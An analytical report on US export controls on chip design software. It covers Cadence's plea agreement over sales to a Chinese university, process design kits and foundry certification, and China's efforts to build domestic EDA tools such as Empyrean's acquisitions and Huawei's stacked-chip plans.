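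The plea agreement provides for three years of probation. Cadence must also audit its own export compliance twice and report to BIS by March 1, 2027, and March 1, 2028. If Cadence breaks the terms, BIS can deny it the right to export. For a company with customers around the world, that threat is probably more serious than another fine.

A penalty cannot undo the exports, though. Nearly ten years passed between the first illegal transaction and the settlement, and the university could use the products for much of that time. Investigators also had trouble getting evidence from China. Cadence produced records collected outside the country, but prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperation because it had not done enough to obtain certain employees' messages or arrange interviews with some staff in China. The salesperson and two of the managers involved lived in China, where an American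 court has little power over them.

Synopsys disclosed in 2022 that it had also received BIS subpoenas for information on transactions with certain Chinese entities, and said it believed it had complied with the rules. A subpoena doesn't establish a violation. In the Cadence case, CSCC's head named American companies that were still doing business with it, and a Cadence executive then told colleagues that these included Cadence's competitors. Any such sales were not necessarily illegal, because a vendor with no reason to connect CSCC with the university did not need an export license on that ground.

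### What keys, updates and support can stop

Three listed companies kept downloading Cadence's software even though Cadence had correctly identified them. Mikron, a Russian chipmaker, did so between October 2016 and August 2018, Huawei between May 2019 and April 2021, and SMIC between April and December 2021. Cadence had procedures for cutting off listed customers, but gaps in its systems allowed the downloads to continue.

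According to BIS, each download was an illegal export. Cadence withheld the keys for most of the software, which provided a second barrier after the downloads had gone through, but the listed companies may have been able to use some of the rest, perhaps with keys they already had.

The keys provided no protection against CSCC, because Cadence's employees emailed them to university staff at university addresses. Keys work well only when the vendor recognizes that a customer is on the list, because otherwise it doesn't know to withhold them.

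License keys also have technical limits. Customers found during the 2025 restrictions that a valid key keeps working until it expires. The vendor may be unable to switch off a tool at a site like the one in Changsha, which had no internet connection. Even after a key expires, engineers keep the RTL code, netlists and finished layouts they produced with the tool, and the foundry can continue making the chip.

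A vendor can stop updates and support immediately, but the customer feels the loss gradually. A team designing another 28-nanometer chip with a method it has used for years may need little help, but a team working on a new process needs fixes for previously unknown bugs and new versions of the tools as the foundry changes its files.

CSCC seems to have needed a lot of help. In a 2019 review of the account, Cadence's sales team planned strong support for the physical design of a 7-nanometer chip and assigned contacts to 15 important people at CSCC. Engineers from both sides met and shared tasks. Cadence's staff also repaired hardware and supervised its installation. When Cadence considered taking back the loaned machines in November 2020, its sales director warned that CSCC was using all of them and could not tolerate further delay to its project. The director had a motive to exaggerate, but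 the complaint from CSCC's head a month earlier also suggests that the loss hurt.

### Foreign offices and hosted tools

A Chinese company that can't buy a tool in China could use it through an office abroad, or rent access to it on someone else's server. There is little public evidence of how often this happens. The university in Changsha needed neither route because it could get the software under a different name.

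When the customer is an office abroad, the vendor has to find out who is behind it, as with CSCC. BIS now requires other companies to do part of this work. Under the November 2026 rule, foundries, data centers and chip exporters have to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences, including import restrictions. These checks could expose a disguised Chinese designer when it orders a chip from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. However, they cover the designer and the chip, not whether the designer had the right to use its software. They would also do little if the office sent its layout to a factory in China.

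BIS has historically taken the view that the ordinary export license requirement doesn't apply to tools hosted on a vendor's server and used remotely. If it wanted to control such use, it would probably find hosted tools easier to police than installed ones. The vendor can see when each customer uses a hosted tool and can end access the same day, without waiting for a key to expire.

The November 2026 rule's control on AI data centers doesn't cover a Chinese engineer's remote use of a placement tool, however advanced the chip being designed. The control applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capability, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Chip design software runs mostly on ordinary server processors, which the control doesn't cover.

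### Unauthorized copies and the need for support

Export controls can't directly stop a company that runs a copied tool without a valid key, since it needs nothing from the vendor. Reliable figures on unauthorized copies in China are hard to find, and the vendors have a commercial interest in the subject. Cadence's annual report mentions money owed by customers on the Entity List, including sums from anti-piracy enforcement and legal settlements, so at least some listed organizations have probably used its tools without paying for them. Cadence doesn't give the amounts or name the organizations, which may have used the tools before the US listed them.

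Export controls may also weaken a vendor's usual remedy, which is to offer to settle with a company caught using unpaid software if it buys a software license. Cadence can still collect money from a listed company for products it lawfully delivered in the past, but it needs an export license to sell the company anything new. The listed company therefore has less reason to stop copying, because it probably can't become a legitimate customer.

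The usual reply is that a copied tool has limited value for advanced chips because designers need constant support from the vendor. CSCC's dealings with Cadence support this. Much of what CSCC received, including the emulators, their repair and the engineers' help with a 7-nanometer design, could not have come from a copied program. A copy also stays at the version its users obtained, while new manufacturing processes keep requiring newer versions.

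The case that software controls can be enforced is much weaker for older processes. A stable tool and an experienced team may be enough to design a 130-nanometer or 28-nanometer chip, and many military systems use such chips. The controls are therefore likely to be evaded most where the US tries to stop military use of ordinary tools.

Even for advanced chips, Huawei is a difficult case for the argument that the controls can be enforced. In the more than six years since the United States added it to the Entity List, the company has kept designing advanced processors, including the Kirin 9030, without normal access to its American suppliers. It had enough engineers and money to do so, but outsiders can't easily tell how far it relied on older American tools, unauthorized copies, Chinese products or its own software.

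## Why do design tools depend on chip factories?

A design tool, whether licensed or copied, contains very little information about the factory that will make the chip. The foundry supplies that information in its process design kit (PDK). For an advanced process, the foundry gives the kit only to customers and partners it has accepted, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. A company that wants to finish an advanced chip depends on both a software vendor and a foundry, and either can refuse to supply it.

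### What the kit contains

For simulation, the foundry supplies transistor models, which are equations that give the current through a transistor at any combination of voltages. For FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors, foundries use BSIM-CMG, a public set of equations from the University of California, Berkeley. Each foundry finds its own parameter values by fitting the equations to the behavior of its transistors, as Shaji explains in *Understanding the PDK Generation Process* (2026). A competitor with the equations but without the values can't predict how a circuit made at that foundry will behave.

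A foundry usually offers transistors with several threshold voltages, the voltages at which they turn on. Transistors with a low threshold are fast but leak more current. The foundry's design kit also has separate sets of values for slow, typical and fast transistors, because no two wafers come out exactly alike. ASAP7, an academic kit for an imaginary 7-nanometer process, has four threshold options and three such sets of values, according to *TNN7* (2022), a paper on brain-inspired circuits.

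The layout rules set the smallest widths, lengths and spacings that the factory can print. In ASAP7, the thinnest wires are 18 nanometers wide and repeat every 36 nanometers, while those near the top of the chip are 40 nanometers wide and repeat every 80. The foundry writes these rules in a technology file for the placement and routing tool, and in much more detail for the layout checker.

Another file describes the stack of metal and insulating layers, so that an extraction tool can calculate the resistance and capacitance of every wire from its shape and its neighbors. The file lists resistance for a range of widths, because very narrow wires have more resistance than their width alone would suggest. *Development of a Predictive Process Design kit for 15-nm FinFETs* (2020), by Bhanushali, Tembe and Davis, describes an academic 15-nanometer FinFET kit with thirteen metal layers.

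The standard cells come with two simplified descriptions. One gives the placement and routing tool each cell's outline, its pins and the areas where wires may not pass. The other is a table of how long the cell takes to switch and how much energy it uses. Engineers produce the table by simulating the finished cell with the transistor models, so an error in the models carries over into every delay in the table. The cells are also hard to design because a FinFET must have a whole number of fins, which limits how finely engineers can adjust its strength. In *Standard Cell Library Design and Optimization Methodology for ASAP7 PDK*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2018) therefore tried every possible transistor size.

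Many of these files work only with a particular vendor's tools. ASAP7 includes simulation models for Synopsys's HSPICE, technology files for Cadence's Virtuoso, and checking and extraction files for Siemens's Calibre, according to SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs*. To support a new vendor's tools, a foundry often has to write another set of files and test that they give the same results, which favors the vendors it already supports.

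### A timing check with numbers

The effect of these files is easiest to see in a timing check on one path through a chip. The numbers below are invented but realistic for a recent FinFET process.

Suppose the kit gives these delays for a NAND gate, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The load is the capacitance the gate has to charge, in femtofarads (fF).

| Time the input takes to rise | Load of 2 fF | Load of 4 fF |
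|---|---|---|
| 10 picoseconds | 12 | 16 |
| 20 picoseconds | 14 | 18 |

If the input rises in 15 picoseconds and the load is 3 femtofarads, the timing tool interpolates between the four entries and gets 15 picoseconds.

The chip must run at 2.5 gigahertz, which leaves 400 picoseconds between clock ticks. Data must reach the receiving flip-flop at least 20 picoseconds before the next tick, so it has 380 picoseconds to arrive. The sending flip-flop takes 30 picoseconds to output its value, and the signal then passes through 14 gates that average 15 picoseconds each. The total is 240 picoseconds, not counting the delay in the wires.

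The path also has four long wires. The delay of a long wire is roughly

0.38 × resistance × capacitance

If the kit gives 25 ohms and 0.21 femtofarads per micrometer, a 100-micrometer wire has a resistance of 2,500 ohms, a capacitance of 21 femtofarads and a delay of about 20 picoseconds. The four wires together add about 80 picoseconds.

The tool then has to allow for variation. In this kit's slow corner, transistors are 15% slower than typical and wires are 10% slower. Neighboring gates also differ at random. Suppose each gate's delay has a standard deviation of 1 picosecond and the differences are independent. The standard deviation for 14 gates is then √14, or about 3.7 picoseconds, and an allowance of three standard deviations is about 11 picoseconds. A cruder tool that treated all 14 gates as 3 picoseconds late would add 42 picoseconds, and the engineers would use extra area and power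 to speed up a path that didn't need it.

| Picoseconds | Typical chip | Slow chip, wires as in the kit | Slow chip, wires as made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop and gates | 240 | 276 | 276 |
| Long wires | 80 | 88 | 110 |
| Random variation | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Arrival | 331 | 375 | 397 |
| Slack against 380 | +49 | +5 | −17 |

With the kit's figures, even a slow chip passes the timing check with 5 picoseconds to spare. If the foundry later changes how it lines the wires, raising their resistance by 25%, and the design team keeps using the old kit, the design will still pass every check because all the tools use the outdated resistance. But slow chips from the factory will need 417 picoseconds per tick, so they will run reliably only up to 2.4 gigahertz.

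A typical chip still works with the real wires and has 29 picoseconds to spare. Only the slower chips fail, so the company may at first blame poor manufacturing. With the new kit, its engineers would have seen the timing violation before tapeout and could have moved the wires to a thicker metal layer.

An error in the other direction can be worse. Suppose data on a very short path must arrive no sooner than 22 picoseconds after a clock tick, and the model predicts 25. If the real transistors are 15% faster than their model, the data arrive after 21.25 picoseconds, which is too early. Slowing the clock won't fix this error, called a hold violation.

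### How a kit matures

Foundries release a kit in numbered versions while still developing the process. The first customers may build test chips with very early versions, but designers typically start at version 0.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel says it has two prospective customers for 14A*. At version 0.9, the foundry has checked the rules and models against real test chips instead of relying on simulation (Killian, 2026, *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9*). Many customers wait for this version before they start a commercial design.

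In *What Is the Intel 14A PDK 0.9, and Why Does It Matter*, a Design & Reuse interview with Intel engineers, Ali Farhang calls the PDK release cycle "the clock that orchestrates technology development". Process engineers, tool vendors and customers plan their work around the same versions. A customer that starts designing with version 0.9 can have its design ready for the factory around the time the process is certified for production.

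Two competing 1.4-nanometer-class processes, both with gate-all-around transistors, have reached that stage.

| Stage | Intel 14A | TSMC A14 |
|---|---|---|
| First kit, or version 0.5 | With customers by May 2026 | Due by the end of 2025 |
| Version 0.9 | Autumn 2026 | November 2026 |
| Version 1.0 | Planned for early 2027 | No published date |
| Volume production | Planned for 2029 | Planned for the second half of 2028 |

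*Intel Accelerates 1.4nm Foundry Push, Targets Mass Production in 2029* (Jeong, 2026) gives Intel's production date, and *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* (Tom's Hardware) gives its date for version 1.0. Both companies release the kit that customers use to begin serious work about two years or more before volume production. If a government cut off a designer's access to new versions at that point, it would do most of the damage long before anyone noticed a missing product.

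### How foundries certify tools

A foundry tests design tools on its new process to check that they interpret its kit correctly, and certifies those whose results are accurate enough. Siemens' *Solido and AI-powered EDA* (2026) describes certification as the foundry's assurance that a tool's output matches the behavior of real silicon. Siemens is advertising its own certificates, but its description fits the categories that TSMC tests. TSMC has thirteen for A14, including placement and routing, timing, power, wire extraction, circuit simulation and the two main layout checks.

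According to the Taiwanese news report *台積電1.4奈米開放設計 2028量產* (黃, 2026), Synopsys had passed all thirteen for version 0.9 of the A14 kit by October 1, 2026, Cadence twelve and Siemens five. TSMC had also validated complete flows from Synopsys and Cadence, both on an Arm processor core, and Siemens's was to follow. A designer starting in November could therefore choose between two full sets of tools. Siemens had passed fewer despite having the same kind of access to TSMC as the other two, so even a vendor that the foundry has invited in can have much work left to do.

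Companies can use a design tool without certification. In July 2026, Siemens still listed its placement and routing tool, Aprisa, as "early access" for the latest version of TSMC's 2-nanometer process, but it was already working with large customers on production chips for that generation. Siemens also offers its own technology files for processes where Aprisa has no certificate. A large customer can accept the risk of an uncertified tool if the vendor's engineers are there to help, so a missing certificate matters more to a company that the vendor is not allowed to support.

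The tool vendors announced certifications for Intel's 14A process in July 2026, about three months before Intel made version 0.9 generally available to customers. Cadence (2026) announced certified flows from synthesis to sign-off, and Siemens (2026) announced certification of its Calibre layout checks and circuit simulators. Synopsys (2026) added design IP for the process, such as memories and high-speed links. All About Circuits points out that such blocks can be as critical as certified tools.

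### Why early vendors gain a lead

New processes often need new features in the tools. Intel's 18A and 14A processes move the power wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signals. Intel (2025) says this allows up to 10% denser packing of cells and up to 4% more speed at the same power. To get these gains, Intel and the tool vendors had to improve routing, change how they shield clock wires, and place signal-boosting buffers differently. A router written for power wires on the front would have wasted much of the new space. As an Intel director says in Bhattacharya's *Process Design Kits* (2026), customers don't get the full benefit of an innovation if the tools don't support it.

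Design tools for TSMC's A14 process also depend on the foundry. The A14 library includes small, fast cells for the paths that limit clock speed and cells with narrower nanosheets for logic that can be slower. Synthesis and placement tools have to assign a cell type to each of billions of gates, and the tool vendor needs TSMC's data to program them to do this well.

The established vendors start this work early. Synopsys (2025) announced in April 2025 that it was already developing tools for A14, some 19 months before TSMC had version 0.9 ready for customers. Cadence was doing the same before TSMC released the first kit, according to I-Connect007's *Cadence, TSMC Team on AI-Driven Flows and IP for Advanced Nodes, 3DFabric*. A competitor that first saw the process at version 0.9 would start just as customers were choosing their tools.

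Early partners can also influence the process itself. Cadence has a multi-year agreement with Intel for design-technology co-optimization on 14A, in which engineers adjust the process, cells and tools together before the rules are final. If a proposed spacing rule makes routing very difficult, the vendor can object while the foundry can still change it. Samsung has comparable ties to Cadence. It certified Cadence's tools for its second-generation 2-nanometer process in 2025, and the two signed a further multi-year agreement on design IP in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Cadence, Samsung Foundry deepen 2nm and 3D‑IC collaboration* (2026).

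The vendor then keeps its lead because the first customers use the tools that are ready and report faults, which helps the vendor improve its product for the next generation. To gain the same experience, a newcomer would need both money and a leading foundry willing to commit engineers' time to an unproven tool.

### Foundry access as a lever

A Chinese company with a complete set of American tools can write and simulate RTL for a 2-nanometer chip, but it can't finish the layout for TSMC unless TSMC supplies its process design kit. A stolen kit would be of little use because it describes TSMC's process, so TSMC would still have to make the chip. For chips made abroad, restricting access to the foundry is therefore a more reliable control than software keys, which users may bypass.

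Governments have mostly restricted finished chips and let foundries decide who gets process design kits. The 2022 control covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, with or without a kit, and the 2024 control on manufacturing technology excludes ordinary kits. Focusing on finished chips is probably sensible, because a foundry can check a customer again before shipping wafers but can't take back files it has already sent.

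The US has much less leverage over chips made in China, because SMIC writes its own kits and the US can't withhold them. When Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, it could keep its RTL, but it had to redo synthesis, layout and sign-off with SMIC's kit for any design it moved there. This took time and probably reduced performance, but Huawei's later processors show that it was possible.

American vendors need an export license to supply tools for advanced chips made in China, so they can hardly tune current versions to SMIC's 7-nanometer process. A Chinese team may still use an older American tool for that process, and SMIC can write the process files for it. But if the tool's router handles a new SMIC rule badly, nobody outside the vendor can easily fix it, and the mismatch will grow as SMIC changes its process.

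Chinese tool vendors can work closely with SMIC but get much less data from the leading foundries. One Chinese company, Primarius, was among the 13 tool partners TSMC listed in April 2026, and TSMC gives its partners some technical information to validate their tools. But TSMC's certification tables for its newest processes cover only tools from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Other vendors lack early design kits, measurements from test wafers and fault reports from the first customers. Without these, a vendor can write a timing tool for a 2-nanometer process but can't show that its results are right.

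Huawei is helping to build a domestic substitute for this relationship. In November 2026, it presented a chain of Chinese tools that it had tested on a real chip project with designers, foundries and packaging companies, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). One of the tools extracts wire resistance and capacitance, which requires measurements from the factory.

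Such projects can make Chinese tools good at the processes China has. They can't supply data on a gate-all-around logic process, which no Chinese foundry yet offers, so the tools will probably trail the leading edge by about as much as SMIC does. That lag hardly matters for a chip that SMIC will make. Controls that keep Chinese designers out of TSMC may even help Chinese tool vendors, because those designers then take their test cases and fault reports to a foundry where American vendors can offer little support.

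### Open and academic kits

Some kits are available to anyone. The American foundry SkyWater publishes one for SKY130, a mature process between 180 and 130 nanometers that has been used to make many production parts, according to SkyWater's *S8 PROCESS DESIGN KIT*. A designer can combine this kit with free tools to get a working chip. The process is good enough for simple controllers and many sensors, and controls on design software can do little to prevent such designs. It can't be used to make a modern AI processor, whose transistors are many generations newer.

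Universities have also built kits that imitate advanced processes. FreePDK45 doesn't correspond to any real factory, so students can practice with it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, as mflowgen's *FreePDK45 and the Nangate Open Cell Library* explains. Arizona State University and Arm developed a similar kit, ASAP7. Designs made with either kit can't be manufactured. *PROBE3.0* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2023) automatically generates kits and cell libraries, with options such as power wires on the back of the chip, to compare the speed, power, area and cost of processes that don't yet exist.

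How much these kits help a tool vendor depends on the tool. A placement program mainly solves a difficult optimization problem, so an imaginary process with realistic rules works well for comparing algorithms. Extraction and timing sign-off have to agree with a particular factory's silicon, and an academic kit has no silicon to compare with. In the timing example, a vendor could use the kit to check that the tool multiplied resistance by capacitance correctly, but not that the wires had 25 ohms per micrometer.

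Peking University's PKP, cited in *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026), now gives China its own open transistor models and predictive kit for gate-all-around technology, the newest transistor type. A Chinese vendor could use the kit to develop a router for nanosheet cells, and train engineers on it, before any Chinese foundry sells such a process. The vendor would still have to recalibrate its tools once it could measure a real factory's process, and until then it could not know how far its predicted delays were from the actual ones.

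## How far can Chinese design tools replace American ones?

Huawei lost normal access to American design software when it was added to the Entity List in May 2019, and it has since worked on replacements with much smaller Chinese companies. In February 2023, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told staff that the company and its Chinese partners had largely replaced foreign design tools for processes of 14 nanometers and above, and would finish testing the replacements that year. Six months later, Huawei launched a phone with a processor made on SMIC's 7-nanometer process. The tools Xu described can't fully account for that chip, so Huawei must have had others, such as older American software or programs of its own.

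### The tool chain of November 2026

Huawei's main partner in this work is Phlexing, a private company in Hangzhou. The two have cooperated since 2019, according to *华为携手行芯推出“韬EDA” 推动国产芯片设计工具发展* (2026), a report in the Chinese electronics journal 电子技术应用. On November 24, 2026, Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, told a Huawei forum in Beijing that Huawei had connected Phlexing's tools with those of other Chinese vendors on a real chip project. TechNode reports that the chairman called this the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain.

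Design tools from different vendors are hard to connect. A router estimates the resistance of each wire while drawing the layout, and an extraction tool later calculates it more exactly. If the two tools come from different vendors and their results differ, a path that meets its timing target in the router may fail the later timing check. When engineers repair that path, the router may disturb another, and this cycle can take weeks. Synopsys and Cadence reduce the problem by using the same calculations throughout their suites.

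Phlexing contributed two tools to the chain, GloryEX for wire extraction and GloryBolt for checking the power supply. It added 27 functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026 through joint projects with Huawei, and plans 30 more for 2027. More than one foundry took part in the linked project, according to 网易's *华为与行芯科技打造“韬EDA”，实现行业首次国产EDA工具串链成功* (2026), a Chinese report on the speech. 凤凰网科技's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026) adds that Huawei and Phlexing have been developing a combined process design kit since 2024 for chips that mix processes and structures.

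Published accounts of the speech do not identify the chip, the process or any other tool vendor. They also do not report whether a foundry has made the chip, or how its speed and power compare with what American tools would have achieved. "Domestic tool chain" could therefore mean a complete flow for a 7-nanometer processor or a partial one for a much simpler chip.

If He was right that nobody had linked Chinese tools on a real project before, Xu's 2023 statement presumably described a collection of separate tools. A team could have had a Chinese program for each step and still struggled to take a design from RTL code to a finished layout. Although He had an interest in claiming a first, this reading would also explain why Huawei was still working on integration more than three years later.

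### Coverage along the design flow

Chinese vendors do best outside the digital flow. The largest, Beijing-based Empyrean, sells complete tool sets for analog, memory, radio-frequency and display circuits, but its digital set still has gaps, according to 杨 (2026), *华大九天收购奇捷科技，加速数字EDA布局*.

Even a complete set of design tools can be more advanced in some steps than in others. When Empyrean went public in 2022, its prospectus described a circuit simulator that supported 5-nanometer processes and other analog tools that supported 28-nanometer processes. A designer could have simulated a 5-nanometer analog circuit with Empyrean's software but would have needed another vendor's tools to draw and check it.

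Primarius and Semitronix, both also listed on Chinese stock exchanges, sell mainly to factories. Primarius makes software that fits transistor models to measurements, and Semitronix designs test structures and analyzes why chips fail in production. In 2024, Primarius had revenue of about 420 million yuan, and Semitronix had about 550 million, much of it from machines that test wafers. Growth at these companies helps Chinese foundries write better design kits but does little to replace a chip designer's synthesis or routing tools. Primarius is now moving closer to designers by buying a supplier of design IP in Chengdu, partly with new shares. China's securities regulator had approved the share issue by August 2026, according to a disclosure about Primarius (概伦电子, 2026).

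| Step | Chinese suppliers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and emulation | UniVista, X-Epic, S2C, HyperSilicon | On sale, but Empyrean still counts emulation as a gap in its range |
| Synthesis | Giga Design Automation | Little public evidence of use on advanced chips |
| Late logic repairs | Easy-Logic | Nearly 100 customers, supports 5 nanometers |
| Placement and routing | Xinxingji and others | Chinese designers have tested it, but it trails foreign tools |
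| Wire extraction and power checks | Phlexing | Part of Huawei's linked tool chain |
| Layout checks | Empyrean | On sale, with a new version for stacked chips |
| Analog, memory and display design | Empyrean | Complete sets |
| Transistor models and yield | Primarius, Semitronix | Sold mainly to chip factories |

Placement and routing is probably the most important gap. *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪* (陈, 2026) reports that Empyrean itself has acknowledged that Chinese vendors now have such tools but remain behind the international level. Xinxingji, whose router AmazeSys is one of the leading Chinese products, works closely with the main Chinese foundries, which gives it process data that American vendors can hardly get for SMIC's advanced lines.

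Supporting 5 nanometers is a much smaller achievement for some tools than for others. Easy-Logic's main product makes late changes to a netlist. Suppose the designers of the multiply-and-add unit discover, after routing it, that the code keeps the wrong ten bits. They could correct the code and run synthesis again, but the new netlist might differ in thousands of places and force them to repeat the layout. Easy-Logic's tool instead searches for the smallest set of gates that turns the old netlist into the correct one. This search mostly involves logic, so the tool needs relatively little information about the factory, whereas a router for the same process would have to obey thousands of layout rules.

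A team may still be able to finish a chip with a weaker tool. In the timing example with the outdated kit, the wires had 25% more resistance than the tool assumed, which added 22 picoseconds to a clock period of 400. A team that couldn't trust its extraction tool to within 25% could reserve those 22 picoseconds and accept a clock about 5% slower. It would also lose some area and power to similar margins elsewhere. Huawei can presumably accept such losses in a phone processor, particularly when Chinese buyers can't get the same phone with a better chip. A company that competes with Qualcomm or Nvidia on equal terms would find them much harder to accept.

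Liu Yu, who designs the architecture of Huawei's Kirin phone processors, said at the November forum that bringing back the company's own chips had also required major changes to its design process and a program covering architecture, manufacturing and tools. Few other Chinese chip companies have enough engineers to do the same.

### Empyrean's finances and its state backing

Empyrean had revenue of 960 million yuan (about $144 million) in the first nine months of 2026, up 19% on a year earlier (张, 2026, *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技*). Cadence alone had revenue of $493 million in China in the same months of 2025. The American vendors' combined share of more than 70% of the Chinese market therefore still looks plausible, although Cadence's revenue includes hardware and design IP.

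In the first half of 2026, Empyrean spent 411 million yuan (about $62 million) on research and development, equal to 73% of its revenue. Nearly three quarters of its 1,527 employees work in research. Synopsys spends far more, over $2 billion a year, though on a wider range of products and at American salaries.

Money from elsewhere in China could close much of that gap. Huawei's research budget for 2025 was 192 billion yuan, and one percent of that is more than twice what Empyrean spends in a year at its current rate. Experienced developers and early access to the newest manufacturing processes are harder to obtain. Empyrean's purchases of smaller companies suggest that a shortage of skilled people is a constraint. It told investors that Easy-Logic would bring it a complete research team, including winners of international contests in EDA algorithms.

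The Chinese state controls Empyrean through China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group, and supports it with grants. These grants added 53 million yuan to Empyrean's profit for the first nine months of 2026, almost twice the reported net profit of 27 million. Without grants and other one-off items, the company would have lost 31 million yuan.

Public funds also invest alongside Empyrean. In August 2026, the company agreed to put 91 million yuan into an investment fund in Hefei, which it described as part of its expansion in EDA (华大九天's *关于与关联方共同投资暨关联交易的公告* (2026)). A regional fund, whose backers include a China Electronics company and funds from Guangzhou, Hefei and Xi'an, is contributing another 270 million yuan. With this support, Empyrean can lose money for years on a digital flow that few customers yet pay for.

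### The Entity List and three purchases

BIS added Empyrean to the Entity List on December 2, 2024, the day it published its rule on software keys. The listing makes it harder for Empyrean to get rival tools to compare with its own, but doesn't prevent anyone from buying Empyrean's software. It may even have helped sales, because some Chinese customers now have a political reason to support the company.

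The greater harm is probably to Empyrean's relations with foreign foundries. A foundry that gives early process data to a vendor on the Entity List has to check whether the data contain anything of US origin, and it gains little if few of the chips it sells are designed with that vendor's tools. Primarius is still a TSMC partner, a relationship that Empyrean would now find hard to build.

In the autumn of 2026, Empyrean announced three deals to fill gaps in its digital tools.

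| Announced | Company | What it adds | Cash price | Empyrean's stake afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Xinxingji | Placement and routing | 149 million yuan | 6.9% |
| October 13 | HyperSilicon | Emulation | 150 million yuan | 15.7% |
| November 1 | Easy-Logic | Logic optimization | 219 million yuan | 73.9% |

The cash prices total 518 million yuan (about $78 million), roughly what Synopsys earns in China in five weeks. For HyperSilicon, Empyrean is also contributing its indirect stake in S2C, another verification company, to promote a merger of HyperSilicon and S2C. 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026) reports that the purpose is to remedy the shortage of emulation tools faster.

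Only the Easy-Logic deal gives Empyrean control. Empyrean already had a stake in Easy-Logic and is buying another 50.4%. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) converts the price to about $32.9 million. The price values the whole company at 434 million yuan, more than 13 times its 2025 revenue. Easy-Logic lost 19 million yuan that year, so Empyrean is paying mostly for the technology and the team. Empyrean announced the deal before the parties had signed the agreement.

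The price of the Xinxingji shares implies a value of almost 2.2 billion yuan for the company, about five times Easy-Logic's. This fits the view that a good router is the scarcer asset. But Empyrean can't merge Xinxingji's code into its own products with only a 6.9% stake. It is still a minority investor in this part of the design flow, where it also bought 7.1% of another developer of routing tools in 2023.

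If the suspended Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, the US restrictions on Empyrean would also apply to Easy-Logic once the purchase closes. Empyrean's stakes in HyperSilicon and Xinxingji would be too small by themselves to extend the restrictions to those companies. Easy-Logic has customers outside China and a research center in Hong Kong, so it may have more to lose from US restrictions than a vendor that works only with Chinese foundries.

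### Why stacked circuits need new tools

China can't import the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip layers, and its own are still in development. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged this in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei therefore wants to make chips faster by shortening the wires between transistors instead of shrinking the transistors.

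Huawei calls this approach the Tau Scaling Law. Tau (τ) is the time constant of a signal's path, which for a simple wire is the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance (DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Tau Law exposes China's EDA gap* (2026)). The main technique, LogicFolding, splits a flat circuit into layers and stacks them. Huawei aims to match 1.4-nanometer chips this way by 2031 (Cao's *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (2026)). Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has called this approach the company's only path for developing chips (DIGITIMES's *Huawei founder endorses Tau Law as sole path for post-Moore chip development* (2026)).

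The gain is easy to estimate for a simple case. A square block folded into two layers takes up half the area, so its sides are about 29% shorter. Suppose its wires shrink in the same proportion. Resistance and capacitance both fall with length, so the delay of a long wire falls by half:

0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5

In the earlier timing example, folding would cut the delay of the four long wires on a typical chip from 80 picoseconds to 40. The shortest workable clock period would fall from 351 to 311 picoseconds, which allows a clock about 13% faster with the same transistors. The connections between the layers would use up part of this gain. Folding does not speed up the gates, so it helps less on a path with few long wires.

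Companies already stack chips, for instance by placing memory on top of a processor. Engineers can set the points where the two parts connect and design each part separately, so ordinary tools handle most of the work. LogicFolding is more demanding because it can put gates from a single path on different layers. The placement tool must then choose a layer as well as a position for each gate. It can shorten a wire by moving a gate to the other layer, but each move uses one of a limited number of vertical connections.

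Extraction also changes, because a wire near the top of one layer affects signals in the layer bonded to it, and a tool that analyzes each layer separately would miss this. Power has to pass through one layer to reach the other, and heat from the inner layer has farther to travel to get out. A hot transistor leaks more current, which produces more heat, so the tool has to calculate power and temperature together.

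Timing analysis may be the hardest part. The layers can come from different wafers, one with slow transistors and the other with fast ones. If engineers check each layer at six combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, two independent layers have 36 combinations. Tools can discard many of these, but only after identifying which are harmless. A mismatch between the layers can also make the clock signal reach two flip-flops at different times and cause a hold violation.

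Huang Yu, Huawei's chief scientist for EDA, said in October 2026 that design tools were the plan's biggest challenge, ahead of manufacturing, according to 快科技's *华为半导体EDA首席科学家黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026). Huang works on design tools and may see their problems most clearly, but also helped explain the plan in public, and so had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

Chinese developers responded quickly to the plan Huawei announced in May 2026. A day later, researchers at Peking University presented a prototype that designs the layers together. Empyrean followed with Argus, a platform for checking the layout of stacked chips. In October, Xpeedic, a Shanghai company that specializes in simulating signals and packages, added a design kit for three-dimensional chips to its software (界面's *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化* (2026)). In a stock exchange filing, Empyrean also cited folded chips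 among its reasons for buying Easy-Logic (华大九天's *关于对外投资暨收购奇捷科技（深圳）有限公司控制权的公告* (2026)).

Chinese vendors have an opportunity here because Huawei can't buy American tools and will pay for software fitted to an unusual manufacturing method. Huawei also gives them test cases, and the factories involved provide measurements that Synopsys and Cadence can't get. Because the field is young, designers have fewer habits and scripts tied to an American product.

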